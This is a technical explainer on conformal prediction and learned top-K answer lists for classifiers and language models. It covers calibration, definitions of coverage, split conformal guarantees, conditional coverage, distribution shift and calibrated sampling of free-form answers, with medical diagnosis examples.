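# Conformal Prediction Sets and Learned Top-K Answer Lists

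## Answer sets and what it means for one to cover the truth

A prediction set is the set of answers a system returns for one question instead of a single answer. Researchers first built these sets for classifiers, which choose among fixed labels, and later extended them to language models, which answer in free text. Conformal prediction, a statistical method from 1998, uses questions with known answers to work out how large the sets must be to contain the correct answer at a rate the user has chosen. A model trained to produce a top-K list instead writes exactly K distinct answers, meant to be the K most likely ones. The reader knows in advance how long the list will be, but not how often it will contain the correct answer.

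*Reaching Beyond the Mode* (Puri, Damani and colleagues, 2026) describes a patient with fever and pain in the lower right of the abdomen. A clinician might suspect acute appendicitis or a right-sided kidney stone, but cannot tell which from the symptoms alone. Suppose a system that has to name one illness names appendicitis and is right for six in ten such patients. The other four get the wrong diagnosis with no mention of the right one, and the output does not show the doctor whether a kidney stone was a close second or very unlikely.

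In medicine, premature closure means committing to a diagnosis on too little evidence. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization*, describe the same failure in language models and point out that overconfidence need not be the cause. A model can have low confidence in a diagnosis and still give it because its decision policy favours answering. Returning two diagnoses would at least show the doctor that the model is unsure. Chzhen, Denis and colleagues (2021), in *Set-valued classification*, a survey of classifiers that return sets, name medicine and aeronautics as fields where wrong predictions are too harmful to tolerate, and where a set can reach error rates that could hardly be expected of a single answer. But larger sets are vaguer, and a set containing every known disease is never wrong but does nothing to narrow the diagnosis.

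### How often an answer is right, and how often a model gives it

Here x is the question, y is a possible answer, and p(y|x) is the probability that y is correct for x. If 60% of the patients with exactly this record have appendicitis, p(appendicitis|x) is 0.6. Similarly, q(y|x) is the probability that an answer sampled from the model is y, which one can estimate by asking the model the same question fifty times and counting how often it answers y. Only training can bring q, which depends on the model, close to p, which depends on the patients.

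The first stage of training does so fairly well. A language model first learns to predict text, using a loss that is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the data. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, propose why this match should extend from single words to whole answers. If a model puts 70% of its probability on its top answer on questions where that answer is right only 60% of the time, shifting some probability to other answers would lower its loss, and training should make such an easy improvement. Across more than 650 experiments on trivia and mathematics, they found that q tracked p in nearly all models with only this first stage of training, provided the models answered directly.

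Later training often rewards a model for correct answers, and the model then earns less reward by matching the frequencies than by always giving the most likely answer. If appendicitis has probability 0.6 and the kidney stone 0.4, a model that samples the two at those rates is right with probability 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52, while a model that always answers appendicitis is right with probability 0.6. The best q is therefore 1 for appendicitis and 0 for the kidney stone, although p has not changed. Consistent with this, Nakkiran and colleagues found that models with later training were often overconfident. Models can also be underconfident. When models from the first stage reasoned step by step through school mathematics, their most frequent answer was almost always right but made up only a weak plurality of the samples, so q was well below p.

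The gap can be very large in commercial models. In *A Semantic-Sampling Framework for Evaluating Calibration in Open-Ended Question Answering*, Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) drew fifty answers per question from each of five such models. On SimpleQA, a benchmark of short factual questions, the most frequent answer from Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier Anthropic model, made up 83.5% of the samples on average but was correct on 48.2% of the questions. Repeated sampling measures agreement among a model's answers, and a model can give the same wrong answer in all fifty samples.

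A model can also write a probability beside its answer. This stated confidence, c, is more generated text. *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (2026) calls it "a separate observable channel". It need not equal q, just as q need not equal p. Hu and colleagues show that when a prompt tells a model that a coin lands heads 70% of the time, the model repeats the figure correctly when asked, but samples its own coin flips from probabilities that do not match it.

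Confidences are calibrated when they match the frequency of being correct: of the answers given 0.7, 70% are right. The remaining 30% are wrong, and that is no failure of calibration. To reward calibration in training one needs a proper scoring rule, a way of scoring stated probabilities under which reporting one's true probability is best on average. Puri and colleagues use the Brier score, the squared difference between c and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and lower is better. If the answer is correct with probability p, the expected score is

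p(1 − c)² + (1 − p)c² = (c − p)² + p(1 − p).

Only the term (c − p)² depends on the stated value c, and it is zero when c = p. With p = 0.7, the average penalty is 0.21 for c = 0.7, 0.25 for c = 0.5, and 0.30 for c = 1. No choice of c brings the average below 0.21, because that part of the penalty comes from the uncertainty of the question itself.

### One correct answer or several

When a doctor sees the patient with abdominal pain, the question "What illness is this?" has one correct answer, which the doctor does not yet know. The question "Which test should I order?" has at least two, because a complete blood count and a urinalysis would both be appropriate. If N is the number of correct answers, the diagnosis is a single-answer question (N = 1) and the choice of test is a multi-answer question (N > 1).

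On a single-answer question, the values of p over all possible answers sum to one because exactly one answer is correct. A multi-answer question can have several correct answers, so the sum can exceed one and most likely does, as Chzhen and colleagues note. For example, if each of the two tests is appropriate with probability 0.9, those two probabilities alone sum to 1.8. But q sums to one on both kinds of question, as long as each sample yields one answer, so q generally cannot equal p on a multi-answer question, even for an ideal model.

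Whether a question counts as single-answer depends partly on who wrote the answer key. ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, has one label per picture, and Chzhen and colleagues reproduce a photograph officially labelled "banana" that also shows an orange and a Granny Smith apple. By contrast, the answer key in DDXPlus, the medical dataset that Puri and colleagues use, is the differential diagnosis, the list of illnesses that the evidence leaves open. Every illness on the list counts as correct, so a kidney stone on it would be a correct answer even for a patient who has appendicitis.

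Unlike a fixed label, a free-text answer can be worded in many ways. Nakkiran and colleagues give the example of the capital of France, to which a model may answer "Paris", "It's Paris" or "The capital of France is Paris". The relevant q is therefore the sum over an answer's wordings. If these three have probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, then q(Paris) is 0.9. In practice, researchers sample many responses and use another language model to group them by meaning. A top-K list needs similar grouping, because otherwise a single answer could fill it in K different wordings.

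How finely to sort answers is a matter of judgment. On programming tasks, Puri and colleagues count two programs as distinct if their syntax trees, the parsed structure of the code, differ. One of their examples lists three "distinct" programs that check whether two numbers have the same number of digits. Two of the three convert both numbers to text and compare the lengths, and differ only in which intermediate result they store.

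### Four quantities called coverage

In conformal prediction, coverage is the probability that the set contains a correct answer. Work on repeated sampling uses the word in nearly the same way. In *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) and *Elicitation or Expansion?* (2026), coverage is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts, also known as pass@k. Attempts may repeat one another, so k attempts can produce fewer than k distinct answers. Coverage differs from accuracy on single answers. *Elicitation or Expansion?* compares several harnesses (the software that runs a model as an agent) on 300 questions with 128 attempts at each, and the harness with the highest average accuracy was not the one that solved the most questions at least once.

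Coverage can also mean the share of the model's own probability q that a set holds. Top-p sampling, a common way of generating text, picks each next word from the smallest set of words whose probabilities reach a chosen total, such as 0.9. Ravfogel, Goldberg and Goldberger (2023), in *Conformal Nucleus Sampling*, tested whether such sets contain the true next word 90% of the time, using OPT models of 125 million to 30 billion parameters on 10,000 sentences from Wikipedia, and found that they do not. The models were overconfident, especially where they appeared most certain, and the larger ones were slightly worse. These models are old, but the failure comes from the gap between p and q, which affects any set chosen to hold 90% of q. *The Coverage Principle* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses the term in a related way, for how much probability a model places on high-quality responses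 before any set is selected.

Some papers on answer lists use "coverage" to mean the share of listed answers that are correct. Puri and colleagues give this formula, but the results they report must be counts rather than shares, at least on the programming tasks, where the figure reaches 1.38 for lists of three. Other papers use the term to mean the share of all correct answers that the list includes. *RL-Guided Temporal Localization for Dual-Channel Retrieval in Long-Horizon Agent Memory* (2026) defines it this way for facts retrieved from an agent's memory, as the number of wanted facts found divided by the number wanted.

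If G is the set of answers the model gives and T is the set of true answers, precision is the share of given answers that are true, |G ∩ T| / |G|, and recall is the share of true answers that the model gives, |G ∩ T| / |T|. *Retrieval-Constrained Decoding Reveals Underestimated Parametric Knowledge in Language Models* (2025) uses both measures for questions such as which teams Lionel Messi has played for.

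The confusion probably comes from single-answer questions, where some of the quantities coincide. With one correct answer, recall is 1 if the set contains it and 0 if not, so average recall equals the probability that the set contains a correct answer, and the average precision of a K-answer list is that probability divided by K. When a question has more than one correct answer (N > 1), the quantities can differ. Suppose a system answers ten questions, each with four correct answers, and lists five answers to each. Two of the five are correct on eight questions, and none are correct on the other two. When sampled, the model produces one of the listed answers 95% of the time.

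| Quantity | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Questions whose list contains a correct answer | 8 of 10 | 0.80 |
| Model's own probability q held by the list | as given | 0.95 |
| Listed answers that are correct (precision) | 16 of 50 | 0.32 |
| Correct answers that the lists find (recall) | 16 of 40 | 0.40 |

If we now cut every list to one answer, keeping a correct one wherever there is one, the share of questions with a correct answer in the list stays at 0.80, precision rises to 0.80, and recall falls to 0.20. The cut therefore leaves "coverage" unchanged, more than doubles it or halves it, depending on which of these three measures the word refers to.

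From here on, coverage means only the probability that the prediction set contains a correct answer. Marginal coverage averages this probability over questions and over the data used to set up the method. Conditional coverage is the same probability for a particular question or kind of question. The two can differ a lot. For example, a method with 99% coverage on half of the questions and 81% on the other half has 90% marginal coverage. The user chooses a miscoverage level α, the rate of misses they will accept, and the target coverage is 1 − α.

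### Fixing the coverage or fixing the size

Conformal prediction fixes the coverage and lets the size of the set vary from question to question, while a learned top-K list fixes the size and lets the coverage vary.

Cortes, Mohri and colleagues (2024), in *Cardinality-Aware Set Prediction and Top-k Classification*, observe that conformal prediction gives no effective guarantee on how large its sets will be. Chzhen and colleagues say that top-K lists do not control the error rate and return K answers however clear or ambiguous the question is. But a top-K list requires less of the model, because it needs only the order of the answers by p. A model whose probabilities are all far too high can still produce the ideal list.

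Other designs fall between these. *Randomized multi-class classification under system constraints* (2025) sets out two optimisation problems. One minimises the average set size under a limit on the error rate, and the other minimises the error rate under a limit on the average set size. A limit on the average still allows long sets on some questions and short ones on others. Chzhen and colleagues decline to call any of these formulations the best, since they suit different applications. For example, a recommender system with a fixed number of slots on the screen needs a fixed number of products.

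An artificial case with known probabilities makes it possible to compare the designs exactly. Suppose a system meets two kinds of single-answer question, easy and hard, equally often. The possible answers have these probabilities of being correct:

| Answer, by rank | Easy question | Hard question |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.03 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 0.02 | 0.15 |
| 5 | – | 0.10 |

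These are values of p, and the system has access to them, so model error does not affect the comparison. If the system returns only the top-ranked answer, it is right on 90% of the easy questions and 30% of the hard ones, or 60% overall. A user who wants the set to contain the correct answer more often must accept additional answers on some or all questions.

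## How conformal prediction guarantees coverage

In the artificial case of easy and hard questions, the system had access to p. A real system has only its model's estimates, which can be badly wrong, so it needs another way to decide how many answers to return. Conformal prediction derives a cutoff from the model's results on questions with known answers. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) focuses on split conformal prediction, the most widely used version, which dates from 2002. It is called "split" because the data is divided into one part that trains the model and another, the calibration set, that fixes the cutoff.

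### The procedure

The user starts with a trained model, n calibration questions that played no part in the training, and a miscoverage level α.

1. Choose a nonconformity score s(x, y), a number that is higher the worse answer y fits question x according to the model. A simple choice is 1 − q(y|x), one minus the model's probability for the answer.
2. Compute the score of the correct answer to each calibration question.
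3. Sort the n scores from lowest to highest and take the one at rank r = ⌈(1 − α)(n + 1)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up. This score is the threshold t.
4. For a new question, return every answer that scores t or lower.

Suppose a hospital has 99 past cases with confirmed diagnoses and sets α = 0.1. Then r = ⌈0.9 × 100⌉ = 90, so the threshold is the 90th lowest of the 99 scores. If that score is 0.85, the model gave the correct diagnosis a probability of at least 0.15 in 90 of the 99 cases. For each new patient, the system then returns every diagnosis with a probability of at least 0.15. If the model assigns 0.55 to appendicitis, 0.25 to a kidney stone and 0.12 to an ovarian cyst, the set contains the first two. If it assigns 0.93 to appendicitis, the set contains only appendicitis. If it assigns 0.1 to each of ten illnesses, the set is empty, which counts as a miss.

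With only eight past cases, r = ⌈0.9 × 9⌉ = ⌈8.1⌉ = 9, but there is no ninth score, so the set must contain every possible answer. Using the highest of the eight scores as the threshold would cover a new case only 8 times in 9, or 88.9% of the time, which is short of the 90% target. With nine cases, r = ⌈0.9 × 10⌉ = 9, so the highest score serves as the threshold. For the same reason, a 99% target needs at least 99 cases.

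### Why the guarantee holds

Let S₁, …, Sₙ be the scores of the correct answers to the calibration questions, and let Sₙ₊₁ be the score of the correct answer to the new question. The system cannot identify Sₙ₊₁ because it does not know which answer is correct, but the proof only requires that Sₙ₊₁ exists. The set contains the correct answer exactly when Sₙ₊₁ ≤ t.

The proof assumes exchangeability, meaning that the calibration questions and the new question were equally likely to come in any order. Independent draws from one source satisfy this, and so do random draws without replacement from a fixed collection, such as a shuffled stack of patient files. If no two scores are equal, the new question's score, Sₙ₊₁, is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to n + 1.

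It remains to show that Sₙ₊₁ ≤ t exactly when that rank is r or lower. If the rank is r or lower, at most r − 1 calibration scores lie below Sₙ₊₁, so the r-th lowest calibration score, which is t, lies above it. If the rank is higher than r, at least r calibration scores lie below Sₙ₊₁, and t is one of them. Since r of the n + 1 equally likely ranks lead to coverage,

P(correct answer in the set) = r / (n + 1) ≥ 1 − α.

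The inequality holds because r is (1 − α)(n + 1) rounded up. With 99 calibration questions, the coverage is exactly 90/100. Rounding up adds less than one rank, so coverage also stays below 1 − α + 1/(n + 1), which is 91% for n = 99.

The n + 1 in the formula accounts for the new question. With 100 calibration questions and a 90% coverage target, the formula sets the threshold at the 91st score, which gives a coverage of 91/101, or 90.1%. Using the 90th score would give only 90/101, or 89.1%.

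Ties between scores can only raise the coverage, since the set includes answers that score exactly t, but they weaken the upper bound. The textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) adds to the bound the probability that the new score equals one of the others.

The proof does not require a good model, so a poor one still reaches the target coverage, but with much larger sets. Angelopoulos and Bates point out that if the scores are random noise, the set will be a random sample of the possible answers, large enough to reach the target. With 100 possible answers and a 90% target, the set would contain about 90 answers.

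The proof requires the user to fix the score before looking at the calibration answers. If the model has trained on the calibration questions, it will tend to fit them better than new ones, so their scores will be too low and the threshold too strict. This problem would arise if a user calibrated a language model on a public benchmark that was in its training data. Choosing between two models by their results on the calibration set also voids the guarantee, and the textbook includes an exercise on why.

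Full conformal prediction is a version that doesn't split the data. It adds the new question to the training data with a candidate answer, retrains the model, checks whether the candidate's score is unusually high, and repeats this for every possible answer. Angelopoulos and colleagues note that this uses the data more efficiently, because no questions have to be held back. But retraining a large language model for each candidate answer would take an impractical amount of computation.

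### What the user is promised

On a single-answer question, the probability that a set C(x) contains the correct answer is the sum of p(y|x) over the answers in the set. Marginal coverage is the average of this sum over questions and calibration sets, so the guarantee amounts to

average of Σ p(y|x), over the answers y in C(x), ≥ 1 − α.

A hospital with a 90% target therefore gets sets that contain at least 90% of p on average, even though it never learns p for any patient. The guarantee does not apply to each patient separately or to the share of q in the set.

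Coverage can fall below 90% if we skip calibration and add answers, starting with the most likely, until they hold 90% of q. This method would give at least 90% coverage on every question if q equalled p, but Angelopoulos and Bates warn that it fails for classifiers in practice, as it did for top-p sampling. Suppose an overconfident model always gives its four candidate answers probabilities of 0.92, 0.05, 0.02 and 0.01, but they are correct 60%, 25%, 10% and 5% of the time. The top answer alone holds more than 90% of q, so the method returns only that answer and covers 60%.

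Conformal prediction with the same model uses the scores of the correct answers, which are 0.08 on 60% of the calibration questions, 0.95 on 25%, 0.98 on 10% and 0.99 on 5%. Given a large calibration set, the threshold for a 90% target is 0.98, because only 85% of the questions have scores of 0.95 or less. The set then has three answers and contains the correct one for 95% of questions. It holds 99% of q, and nobody could have known to choose that share without checking the model against known answers. If a model is underconfident instead, a set holding 90% of q may include dozens of answers when two or three would be enough.

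On a multi-answer question, the sum of p over the set no longer equals the coverage, because several answers can be correct. The procedure still works if the user takes the lowest score among the correct answers to each calibration question. The same proof then guarantees that the set contains at least one correct answer at the target rate.

Someone who wants most of the correct answers needs a guarantee on recall instead, which Angelopoulos and Bates provide with an extension called conformal risk control. It loosens the threshold until the average share of correct answers missed on the calibration questions is slightly below α. With 1,000 calibration questions and α = 0.1, that average must be at most 0.0991, and the sets will then contain at least 90% of the correct answers on average.

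### Two standard scores

The guarantee holds for any score, so a score is chosen for how large its sets are and how evenly they cover different questions. Two scores are standard for classification, and both use only the model's probabilities.

With the score 1 − q(y|x), one probability cutoff applies to all questions. If q equals p, this gives the smallest average set size for a given marginal coverage. Each answer adds one to the size of its set and its own p to the coverage, so the way to reach the target with the fewest answers is to include those with the highest p, whichever questions they belong to. Coverage is lower on hard questions, where no answer has a high p and many fall below the cutoff. Angelopoulos and Bates write that the method tends to "undercover hard subgroups and overcover easy ones".

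Adaptive prediction sets use a cumulative score, which is an answer's probability plus that of every better-ranked answer. For the patient with 0.55 on appendicitis, 0.25 on a kidney stone and 0.12 on an ovarian cyst, the scores are 0.55, 0.80 and 0.92. With a threshold on this score, the system adds answers until they hold a certain share of q, as it does with the shortcut. Here, though, calibration determines the share. If q is close to p, hard questions get sets long enough to cover them about as well as easy ones.

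The easy and hard questions from the previous section show the difference. Suppose the system knows p, the calibration set is very large, and the target is 80%.

| Score | Answers returned, easy | Answers returned, hard | Coverage, easy | Coverage, hard | Marginal coverage | Average size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One minus probability | 1 | 3 | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.825 | 2.0 |
| Cumulative probability | 1 | 4 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 2.5 |

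Using one minus probability as the score gives sets that are half an answer smaller on average than those from the cumulative score, but coverage on hard questions falls below the 80% target. The cumulative score overshoots the target because of ties. The top answer to an easy question and the fourth answer to a hard one both have a cumulative score of exactly 0.90, and the correct answer is one of these on more than half of all questions. A threshold just below 0.90 would cover only 37.5% of questions, and raising it to 0.90 increases coverage directly to 90%. Breaking ties at random would bring coverage to 80%, but Angelopoulos and Bates say that practitioners usually ignore this refinement.

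These advantages depend on the accuracy of the model's probabilities, and only marginal coverage is guaranteed if the probabilities are wrong. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that, under some technical conditions, the sets approach the ideal ones as the model's probabilities approach p. Sets based on one minus probability approach the smallest average size for their marginal coverage, and sets based on the cumulative score approach the smallest size that covers every question at the same rate.

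The cumulative score can also produce very large sets when there are many possible answers. *Conformal Prediction Sets for Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (Kotla and Kotla, 2025) applied it to Gemma-2B, a small Google model that chooses each next token (a word or piece of a word) from 256,000. For a 90% target, the calibrated threshold was 0.985. The sets needed 847 tokens on average to reach that share of q, because each token after the first few added almost nothing. Excluding tokens that had never received more than a negligible probability on separate data cut the average to 142, with coverage still at about 91%.

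Besides keeping the average set small, it can be useful to produce more sets with exactly one answer. A single answer lets the user act at once, while two may already require a human to look at the case. Wang, Sun and Dobriban (2025), in *Singleton-Optimized Conformal Prediction*, therefore designed a score that favours sets of one. On images and multiple-choice questions, it increased the frequency of such sets, sometimes by more than 20%, with little effect on average size. The user can also take an answer's rank as its score, which makes every set the same length apart from ties.

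### Coverage after calibrating once

The guarantee averages over calibration sets, but a hospital usually calibrates once and then uses the same threshold for months. Its coverage during those months is a fixed number that may be above or below 90%. Vovk (2012), in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, studied how far this number can stray from the target. ("Inductive" is an older word for the split version.)

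If the questions are independent draws from one source and the scores have no ties, the coverage follows a Beta distribution with parameters r and n + 1 − r. The coverage at any threshold is the share of new questions whose correct answer scores at or below it. If each of the n calibration scores is replaced by the coverage it would give as a threshold, the results are n independent draws from the uniform distribution between 0 and 1. The threshold is the r-th lowest calibration score, so its coverage is the r-th lowest of these draws, which has the Beta distribution above. When (1 − α)(n + 1) is a whole number, the coverage has mean 1 − α and variance α(1 − α)/(n + 2).

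For n = 99 and α = 0.1, the variance of the coverage is 0.09/101 and the standard deviation is about 0.03. Coverage of 87% or 93% would not be unusual, and 46% of calibration sets give coverage below 90%. The spread shrinks slowly, roughly in proportion to 1/√n. Angelopoulos and Bates recommend about 1,000 calibration questions, which typically puts coverage between 88% and 92%.

A user who wants a lower risk of coverage below 90% can choose a higher rank. With 99 questions, taking the 94th score instead of the 90th reduces that risk from 46% to 6%. Average coverage rises to 94%, which requires larger sets.

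This stronger result requires independent draws, not just exchangeability, and it does not extend to full conformal prediction. Angelopoulos and colleagues construct a score for which, with probability close to α, the training set gives no coverage at all on new questions. The score is contrived, and they expect ordinary scores to behave better. *Training-conditional coverage for distribution-free predictive inference* (2022) reports that, before its own results, nobody had a comparable finite-sample guarantee outside split conformal prediction and closely related methods.

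The known distribution of coverage also helps catch mistakes. Angelopoulos and Bates suggest splitting the data into calibration and test questions many times and checking that the average coverage is close to the target. A deviation too large to be chance suggests a faulty implementation. One of Kotla and Kotla's results would fail this check. When they sharpened the model's probabilities without removing any tokens, they reported 76.4% coverage against a target of 90%, with 3,000 calibration questions and 2,000 test questions. Chance would move the figure by about one percentage point. Sharpening only changes the score, and any score reaches the target after recalibration, so the shortfall probably comes from an error in the procedure.

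### Coverage for a particular question

Prediction sets can have 90% marginal coverage while failing completely for part of the population. In an example from Angelopoulos and Bates, the sets always contain the correct answer for 90% of people and never for the other 10%.

Ideally, coverage would be at least 90% for every possible question. No useful method can guarantee this without assumptions about the data, a result that Angelopoulos and colleagues credit to Vovk's 2012 paper and to Lei and Wasserman (2014). The result applies when the questions vary continuously, so that no question comes up twice. Any method that guarantees coverage of at least 1 − α for every question, whatever the data source, must then include each possible answer to each question with probability at least 1 − α over the calibration data. At 90% coverage, such a method does no better than a rule that ignores the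 question, returns all possible answers 90% of the time and returns nothing the other 10%.

The proof relies on the fact that a finite calibration set can't rule out very rare cases. Let x be any question and y any absurd answer to it, such as a broken toe for the patient with abdominal pain. Suppose a second world is identical to ours except that, with a tiny probability ε, the question is x and its correct answer is y. In that world, a method with guaranteed conditional coverage must include y in the set for x at least 90% of the time. But n calibration questions from that world contain one of these special cases with probability at most nε, and otherwise look just like data from ours. Since ε can be arbitrarily small, the method must also include y at least 90% of the time in our world.

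Typed questions do not vary continuously, since there are only so many strings of text. But according to Angelopoulos and colleagues, Duchi and colleagues (2024) extended the result to cases where each possible input has an extremely small probability. Detailed questions put to a language model roughly fit this description, since few recur word for word.

Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, asked whether it would be easier to meet a weaker requirement, such as 90% coverage in every group that makes up at least a share δ of the population, without naming the groups in advance. Running ordinary conformal prediction at miscoverage level αδ is a crude way to meet it. With α = 0.1 and δ = 0.1, overall coverage is at least 99%, so even if all the misses fall in one group with a tenth of the population, that group still has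 at least 90% coverage. For numerical answers and continuously varying questions, Barber and colleagues proved that no method can do substantially better than this. Later methods get closer to conditional coverage by making stronger assumptions. *Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control* (2025) gives the example of Zhang and Candès (2024), who assume that the scores follow a mixture of distributions.

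Coverage is much easier to guarantee for a few groups that the user names beforehand. The hospital can divide its calibration cases into, say, children and adults, and compute a separate threshold for each. The original proof applies within each group, so at α = 0.1 both have at least 90% coverage. At this α, a group with fewer than nine calibration cases gets sets that include every possible answer. Each group needs far more than nine for its coverage to be stable.

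The same idea works for groups defined by the correct answer. A screening programme may want 95% coverage both among patients who have cancer and among those who do not. A new patient's group is unknown, so the system tests each candidate answer against a threshold from past cases with that answer. It includes "cancer" if its score is no worse than the threshold from past cancer cases, and does the same for "normal" using past normal cases. This becomes impractical when there are many rare answers. If a calibration set has five cases of each of 200 illnesses and α = 0.1, every set will contain all 200. When there are many classes, Ding and colleagues (2023) cluster them so that each threshold is based on more data.

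If the user has not named any groups, Angelopoulos and Bates suggest measuring coverage separately for test questions whose sets contain one, two, or more answers. Low coverage in any of these categories shows that the sets do not adapt properly to difficulty. The check finds uneven coverage but does not correct it.

### When new questions differ from the calibration questions

Exchangeability fails when the new questions come from a different source than the calibration questions. Angelopoulos and Bates describe a system that predicts diseases from MRI scans, calibrated on equal numbers of infants and adults and then deployed where 95% of the patients are adults. The threshold is based on a different mix of patients, so the coverage guarantee no longer holds. Updating the model has a similar effect, because the old threshold was computed from the old model's scores.

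A change in the mix of easy and hard questions can reduce marginal coverage more when coverage differs more between the two kinds. In the artificial case with an 80% target, the one-minus-probability score covers 90% of easy questions and 75% of hard ones. If hard questions go from half of the total to nine tenths, marginal coverage falls from 82.5% to 0.1 × 0.90 + 0.9 × 0.75 = 76.5%, below the target. The cumulative score covers 90% of both kinds, so its marginal coverage stays at 90%.

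Reweighting the calibration questions can correct for this kind of change. Each question's weight is the share of such questions now divided by their share in the calibration set. In the MRI example, an infant gets a weight of 0.05/0.5 = 0.1 and an adult 0.95/0.5 = 1.9. The threshold is then the lowest score at which the calibration questions scoring at or below it hold at least 1 − α of the total weight, which includes the new question's weight. In the artificial case, easy questions get a weight of 0.2 and hard ones 1.8. Scores up to the old threshold of 0.80 now hold only 76.5% of the total weight, so the threshold rises to 0.85. Hard questions get a fourth answer, and marginal coverage rises from 76.5% to 90%, above the target again.

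The full guarantee holds again if the probabilities p(y|x) are the same as before and the user knows how much more or less common each kind of question has become. A new virus that causes the same abdominal pain would violate the first condition, because it would change how likely each illness is for a given record. The second condition is easy to meet for infants and adults, where counting patients is enough. It is much harder to meet for free-text questions, because there is no obvious list of kinds to count.

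When the data drift gradually in unknown ways, users can give recent calibration questions more weight. Angelopoulos and Bates give a bound for fixed weights:

coverage ≥ 1 − α − 2 Σ wᵢεᵢ.

Here wᵢ is the normalised weight of calibration question i, and εᵢ measures, from 0 to 1, how much that question's source differs from the new question's source. If every εᵢ is 0.05 and α = 0.1, the guaranteed coverage drops from 90% to about 80%. Giving old questions less weight lowers the sum if they differ most, but the threshold then depends on fewer questions, so coverage varies more from one calibration set to the next. The user never knows the εᵢ exactly and has to choose the weights by judging how fast the questions are changing.

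## Conformal sets when a language model writes free-form answers

On a multiple-choice question, a language model can work as a classifier. Suppose an exam describes the patient with abdominal pain and offers four diagnoses, A to D. Rescaling the model's probabilities for the four letters to sum to one gives q for each option, and the procedure from the previous section applies unchanged. Any coverage target can be met, because a set with all four letters always contains the correct one.

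Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) had models answer medical questions from two multiple-choice collections without seeing the options, in *Set-Valued Prediction for Large Language Models with Feasibility-Aware Coverage Guarantees*. The system can then no longer score every possible answer, because a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens, like Gemma-2B's, allows about 10⁵⁴ texts of ten tokens. Instead, it has to sample some responses, which form the question's candidate pool, and choose among them.

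Free-form answers are also harder to compare than multiple-choice letters, because someone has to decide whether "nephrolithiasis" in the pool means the same thing as "kidney stone" in the answer key. And the pool may contain no correct answer, in which case no threshold can put one in the set.

### Sampling until the set is good enough

*Conformal Language Modeling* (Quach, Fisch and colleagues, 2023) replaces the search through all answers with a calibrated sampling procedure that draws one response at a time and applies three cutoffs.

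1. Discard the response if its quality score is too low. The score is the model's own probability for the text, adjusted for length.
2. Discard it if its wording overlaps too much with a response already in the set.
3. Otherwise add it to the set, and stop once a confidence score for the whole set is high enough.

The system also stops when it has used up its budget, which was 20 responses in all their experiments.

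If each response to a question were correct independently with the same known probability, say 0.3, seven responses would be enough for a 90% target, because all seven would be wrong with probability 0.7⁷, or about 8%. In practice this probability is unknown and varies from question to question, so Quach and colleagues let the stopping rule depend on the responses themselves, for example on the quality of the best one so far or on the total quality of the set.

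A method called Learn Then Test chooses the cutoffs. For each combination of cutoffs, it runs the sampler on the calibration questions and counts the misses, meaning questions whose set contains no acceptable response. It then computes the probability of so few misses if the true miss rate were α, and accepts the combination only if that probability is at most δ, a small number such as 0.05. With 100 calibration questions, α = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, five or fewer misses would occur with probability 0.058 and four or fewer with probability 0.024. A combination therefore passes with at most four misses, whereas ordinary split conformal prediction would allow nine.

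If hundreds of combinations were tested this way, some bad ones would pass by chance. To prevent this, the method uses part of the data to rank the combinations from most to least promising, then tests them in that order on the rest and stops at the first failure. A bad combination can then pass only if the first bad one in the order passes, which happens with probability at most δ. From the combinations that pass, the method picks the one that best balances small sets with few wasted samples.

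The resulting guarantee is

P(coverage on new questions ≥ 1 − α) ≥ 1 − δ,

where coverage is the probability that the set contains at least one acceptable response, and the outer probability is over calibration sets. A hospital that calibrates once with δ = 0.05 therefore runs at most a 5% risk of coverage below 90%. With the ordinary threshold and 99 past cases, that risk was 46%.

The calibration questions and the new ones must be independent draws from the same source. This rules out successive turns of a conversation, since each turn depends on the last. The guarantee is also useful only if the test of acceptability reflects real quality. If the model too rarely writes an acceptable response within the budget, no combination passes, and the user has to give up the target or the task.

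Quach and colleagues tried the method on chest X-ray reports, news summaries and TriviaQA, a collection of trivia questions. Across 100 random splits of the data, the average miss rate often matched the target and never exceeded it. On TriviaQA, stopping rules based on quality gave sets that were, on average over the achievable targets, less than half as large as those from a rule that only counted samples.

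In a long response, one false sentence can make the whole report unacceptable. The same paper therefore calibrates another cutoff for highlighting individual sentences, so that all the highlighted sentences are correct at a chosen rate. On one difficult X-ray, no sentence reached the cutoff, so none was highlighted. These printed examples used a modest target of α = 0.7 for both reports and sentences, which guarantees an acceptable report for only 30% of X-rays.

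### The coverage ceiling

A set chosen from a pool can contain a correct answer only if the pool does. The pool's hit rate, meaning the share of questions whose pool contains a correct answer, is therefore a ceiling on coverage. Li and colleagues turn this into a check that a user can run before choosing α. The user samples a fixed number of responses to each of n calibration questions and counts the m questions with no correct response. The minimum achievable risk is then

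m / (n + 1).

To build the sets, the system gives each response a reliability score and keeps those above a cutoff. It uses the strictest cutoff that satisfies

(misses + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α,

where the misses are calibration questions whose set contains no correct answer.

Suppose that 150 of 999 calibration questions have no correct response in the pool. The minimum achievable risk is 150/1,000 = 0.150. Keeping every response still leaves 150 misses, so the cutoff rule requires α to be at least 151/1,000 = 0.151. These pools therefore cannot provide 90% coverage (α = 0.1). Chance error in the estimated miss rate is only about one percentage point, so an unlucky sample of calibration questions would not explain the shortfall.

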